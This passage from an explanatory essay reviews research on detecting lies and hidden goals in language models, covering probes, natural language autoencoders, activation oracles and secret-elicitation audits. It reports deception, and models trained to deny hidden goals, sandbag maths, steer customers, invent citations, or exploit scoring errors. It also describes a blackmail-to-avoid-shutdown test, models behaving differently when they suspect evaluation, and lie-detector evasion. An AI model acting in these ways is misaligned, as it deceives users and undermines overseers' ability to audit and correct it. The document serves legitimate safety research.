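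A fourth detector, a language model that read the whole transcript including the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. That figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. The test doesn't measure how well the judge would do on a model that didn't write such thoughts down.

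Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *weak hope* is that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, even if they respond to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The *strong hope* is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that it is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. An argument for a system's safety could rest on such a claim. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach. Better test results would still leave a circularity, because verifying a model organism's hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that some method can expose.

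### Larger probes and more data

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, got better results on some of the same model organisms in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They assembled a training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. Most of these are *contextual falsehoods*, which can be labelled from the text alone because they contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Labelling *introspective falsehoods*, such as denying a hidden goal, also requires knowledge of the model, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. The researchers tested whether probes trained on contextual falsehoods would detect introspective ones.

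They also built a larger probe, called the *axial probe*. It is a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. It combines activations from six layers and from every token in the last exchange, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe uses one layer and a simple average.

To score a reply, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer "Yes" for the model. They record the probe's score, replace "Yes" with "No", and subtract the second score from the first. If the reply was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" admits the first, so the difference should be higher than after an honest reply. The subtraction also removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

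In one example, a model consistently answered C to a question about the Stone Age. Hollinsworth and colleagues then told it that the answer key said C in one run and D in another, and it followed the key both times without mentioning it in the answer. They asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. "Yes" is true in the first run, where the score difference was −14.81, and a lie in the second, where it was −0.48. The lie ranks higher, as it should, although both differences are negative.

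For the hidden-goal test, they used seven types of organism from Cooney and colleagues and built an eighth, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They compared each organism's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have. They used the chain of thought to check the labels, then removed it before applying the probe. The table compares the axial probe with a simpler baseline, the probability the model gives to "No" relative to "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

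| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Answer-probability AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers customers to Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
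| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths organism. Its median AUROC was 0.908, no better than the 0.913 achieved using the model's own answer probabilities. The probe detected lies that the transcript alone could not reveal, but on these organisms, checking how much probability the model gave to "No" would have worked as well.

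The probes had a clearer advantage on lies that models had not been trained to tell for an experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues put politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which sometimes repeat official falsehoods. On every Qwen model but the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while the answer probabilities scored between 0.70 and 0.96 across all the Qwen models. However, each model's honest answers came from at most 22 questions, so the probes may have partly distinguished topics rather than lies from honest answers. The labels also depended on whether a judge considered an answer false, which is weaker evidence that the model believed it was false.

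The maths organism raises Smith and colleagues' objection again. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe was right and that the organism did not believe it had the goal when asked. They note that it tends to reason "I am trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms reason "I know the user is male". When they put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But the example also put evidence against the denial into the text, making the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. And if a missed lie can always be reclassified as a sincere denial, no test can count against the probe.

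The Bird Labs organism is a more convincing case of a missing belief. Its instructions state whether the user is an enterprise customer or on the free tier. In test questions about renting computer chips, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free users. It denies having a hidden goal in both settings. The probe caught 94% of the enterprise denials at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials at the same threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier setting activates a different *persona*, a character the model adopts in a given context, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. The denial would then be sincere, even though the same network pursues the goal with enterprise customers. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would miss the goal even with a working lie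 detector.

### Why the two studies differ

The appendix to *Telling FIBS* compares the axial probe with the "did you lie?" probe of Cooney and colleagues on the seven shared types of organism. With honest answers to control questions as the negative cases, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the older probe 0.75. Unlike in the table above, the axial probe had the chain of thought in its context here.

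Some of the gap comes from the probe's design. Simple one-layer probes trained on the FIBS data had medians from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap when compared with the best layer, chosen after the fact, and all of it when compared with the worst. The two studies also used different training data, questions and control cases, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on answers about which country a city is in, a far narrower set of lies than FIBS. The larger probe did not help everywhere, and it scored about 0.04 lower on the maths organism.

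The studies look further apart than they are because Cooney and colleagues emphasize balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasize AUROC. In the hidden-goal test, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies at a false-positive rate of 2%, which is a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. That is close to the older probe's 0.65, even though the axial probe's threshold was fitted to each organism's own honest denials. The new results strengthen the weak hope but fall far short of the reliability that the strong hope requires.

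Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes as monitors of AI agents. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sabotage benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. Developers might also want to use such probes in training, but Cundy and Gleave reported in 2025 that training a model against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion.

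## Putting activations into words

A lie probe tests for one thing, which its designers chose in advance and trained it to detect using examples they could label. Researchers don't train probes for thoughts they haven't imagined or concepts people have no name for. Several newer methods start from an activation and are meant to describe whatever it contains.

### From activation to text and back

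Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has used one such method in audits before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. A round of training goes as follows:

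1. Run some text through the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and record an activation h from a middle-to-late layer, scaled to length 1.
2. Give the verbaliser a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only those paragraphs to the reconstructor, which outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Compute the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to small distances.

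This training needs no labels, but it also doesn't require the verbaliser's output to be readable. A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune both modules on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to imagine what a language model reading a passage would be "thinking about", rather than to summarise the passage literally. After this fine-tuning, the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training for 60% to 80%. Always guessing the average activation would score 0%.

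The method has revealed things nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they then found such examples.

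The researchers also tested whether an explanation reflected something the model was using. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match the edit in about half of the attempts.

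### What reconstruction rewards

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a good reconstruction shows that an NLA's text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. A description can identify something without being true of it. At a party, "the man drinking champagne" may lead you to the right person even if his glass contains sparkling water.

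Such errors are common. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The wrong title reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly because it still indicates the right subject. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the explanations are about 64% accurate on general topics and 24% accurate on specific quotes or numbers.

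In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced claims one at a time with false alternatives to measure how much each mattered to reconstruction. In an NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a noticeable effect. The true share is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist.

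Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to judge which candidate description better matched the real activation, a comparison a human reader could not make. The reconstructor picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the two descriptions differed by a single false claim, it picked the right one only 60.2% of the time (sample size 35, standard error 6.7 points), which isn't clearly better than guessing. One weakness of the test is that Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's own text as the true description. If that text already contained several errors, both candidates were partly false.

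More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that it rose in three models trained for the study. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. This measure is too strict for hidden thoughts, because a correct report of a thought that isn't in the text would also count as unsupported.

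Lek and colleagues also show that rewarding reconstruction can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still output a single vector, and left and right average to zero. In general, the lowest expected squared distance is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of the activations compatible with the description. Here μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbaliser gets no reward for including it. Their alternative rewards text that helps a second network remove noise from the activation, which "horizontal" does. In their experiments, unsupported claims grew less during training with this reward.

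The two modules might also develop a private code. In all five standard training runs on synthetic data, Dingeto found false wording that the reconstructor relied on but that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. The larger NLAs show little sign of this. Paraphrasing the Claude explanations or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction.

### Tests that Claude did not mention

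People can check a claim about a text by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what a model suspects that way. This problem affects Anthropic's best-known use of NLAs, which was to find out whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without mentioning it. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never wrote in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

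Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model judge whether the explanation indicated awareness of being evaluated. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one of its explanations was. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The model never voiced awareness on seven of those 10 evaluations, and voiced awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test.

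False alarms can't easily explain the higher figures. With 50 chances per transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts, but the same procedure flagged under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. It also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. However, some positives may show only that the model recognised a familiar kind of problem, which is weaker than suspecting a trap. For SWE-bench, an explanation counted if it mentioned the benchmark's format.

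It is harder to rule out that the verbaliser is guessing that the situation is a test. The verbaliser is a modified copy of a capable model, so it might be able to guess this from an activation that encodes only "exam-style chemistry question". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. A guessing verbaliser would produce the same result, since the rewriting also removes the clues it would guess from. In a more informative experiment, they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector lowered it. The NLA can therefore detect such a representation when it is present.

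The researchers don't treat the percentages as the model's degree of belief. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than appeared in the model's response, partly because it sampled only 50 of the response's several thousand tokens.

### Questions and single words

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Its training data are activations from conversations where the answer is known, for instance because the assistant was told what to talk about. An auditor can ask an oracle about a specific suspicion, whereas an NLA's output may not mention it.

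But the oracle can also guess from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had a minimal training recipe, so better-trained ones may be more reliable. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compared a publicly released oracle with an agent that had no special training. The agent looked up similar activations in a database of 26 million, read the texts they came from, and formed hypotheses. The agent was better than the oracle at finding the main concepts in an activation, which suggests the oracle had not learned much beyond what can be retrieved from examples.

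In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues produce lists of single words instead. Their *Jacobian lens* uses a derivative that measures how much a small change in an activation at a given layer changes the model's final layer, at the current token or any later one. They average this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by that matrix, and then by the matrix the model normally uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top-scoring token in several layers.

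They edited these representations to test whether doing so changed the model's behaviour. The model silently chose a sport, and "Soccer" scored highly just before it answered. Replacing the Soccer direction with the Rugby direction made it answer "Rugby". They then split each concept's representation into a part built from at most 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

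Some of that difference is built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The result still shows that a small part of the activation largely determines what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in this part during safety tests, and removing them sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before. This shows that recognising a test can change the model's behaviour, which the NLA percentages alone could not establish. The lens misses concepts that need more than one token, and it isn't designed to read information that the model uses but is not disposed to put into words.

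### Guessing a model's secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared inner tools with simpler ones on secrets that they had planted themselves. They trained three families of models to use a secret and deny it:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- A second model follows an extra instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of characters, and never reveals what it says.
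- The gender models give advice that assumes the user is a man, or a woman, and deny knowing which.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given a transcript and the output of one tool. It had five guesses at the hidden instruction and one at each of the other secrets. The inner tools included the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words score highest, and *sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation down into a small number of learned features.

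Both tools raised the auditor's success rate in most settings on ordinary requests, where the secret shaped the reply. They generally did not help when applied to the original models, which had not yet learned a secret. The auditor was therefore getting information from the secret-keeping model's internals, not just benefiting from extra hints.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, a much cruder method called *prefilling* did better. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling, or a variant in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded over 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and on gender. Inner tools also helped on these two, but less, and nearly every method failed on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues' explanation is that a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the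 secret, so the secret may not be in the activations. Inner tools therefore work better when the auditor applies them while the model is using what it knows.

Testing on planted secrets can also make tools that look inside the model seem better than they are. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. Traces of the secret then appeared throughout the activations, and these tools did unrealistically well on Taboo. Prefilling also has an advantage in these tests, because the models were trained to resist direct questions but not to resist having the start of their answer written for them.

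NLAs did better than other tools in a harder audit, though most runs still failed. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. According to Anthropic, an auditing agent with NLAs identified the motive in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data, and in under 3% with other tools. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained knowledge of those scoring errors. It may have drawn some of the answer from those weights, which is useful to an auditor but doesn't show that the thought was in the activation.

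*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't disclose it when asked. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped an investigating agent, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that gave good evidence on their own did not improve the agent's results.

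Researchers can also test these methods on secrets they didn't plant, using censored Chinese models like those on which Hollinsworth and colleagues tried their probes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. Removing the usual chat formatting, or putting examples of candid answers in the prompt, made truthful replies more common. Asking a model to judge its own answers detected lies well, and probes were an alternative that needed less computation. No technique eliminated the false answers. In all these comparisons except the Haiku audit, methods that only prompt the model matched or beat those that look inside it.

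### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In every case so far, people already had a word for the secret. A superhuman system may rely on concepts that nobody has named, in which case neither a prompt nor a verbaliser has words for them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues studied such a system, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

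They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They kept a direction only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if the concept it represented could be taught. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other such positions.

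Four grandmasters then solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in further examples of the same concepts, and solved new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With so few players, practice and differences in puzzle difficulty could account for part of the improvement.

The study offers a way to do ontology translation without first defining the concept in words, because the grandmasters learned it from examples. If the gain is real, experts can extend their own concepts some way towards those of a stronger system. The gain doesn't show that the grandmasters learned the same concept as AlphaZero, because a player might find the right move for a different reason.

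Chess is also an easier setting for this because the whole board is visible, both sides agree on what counts as winning, and a player who doubts a move can play the position out against a strong engine. The owners of the vault with the tampered camera have no such check. To teach them the predictor's concept of a missing diamond, someone would have to choose examples where the diamond was really gone, including some where the footage looked perfect.
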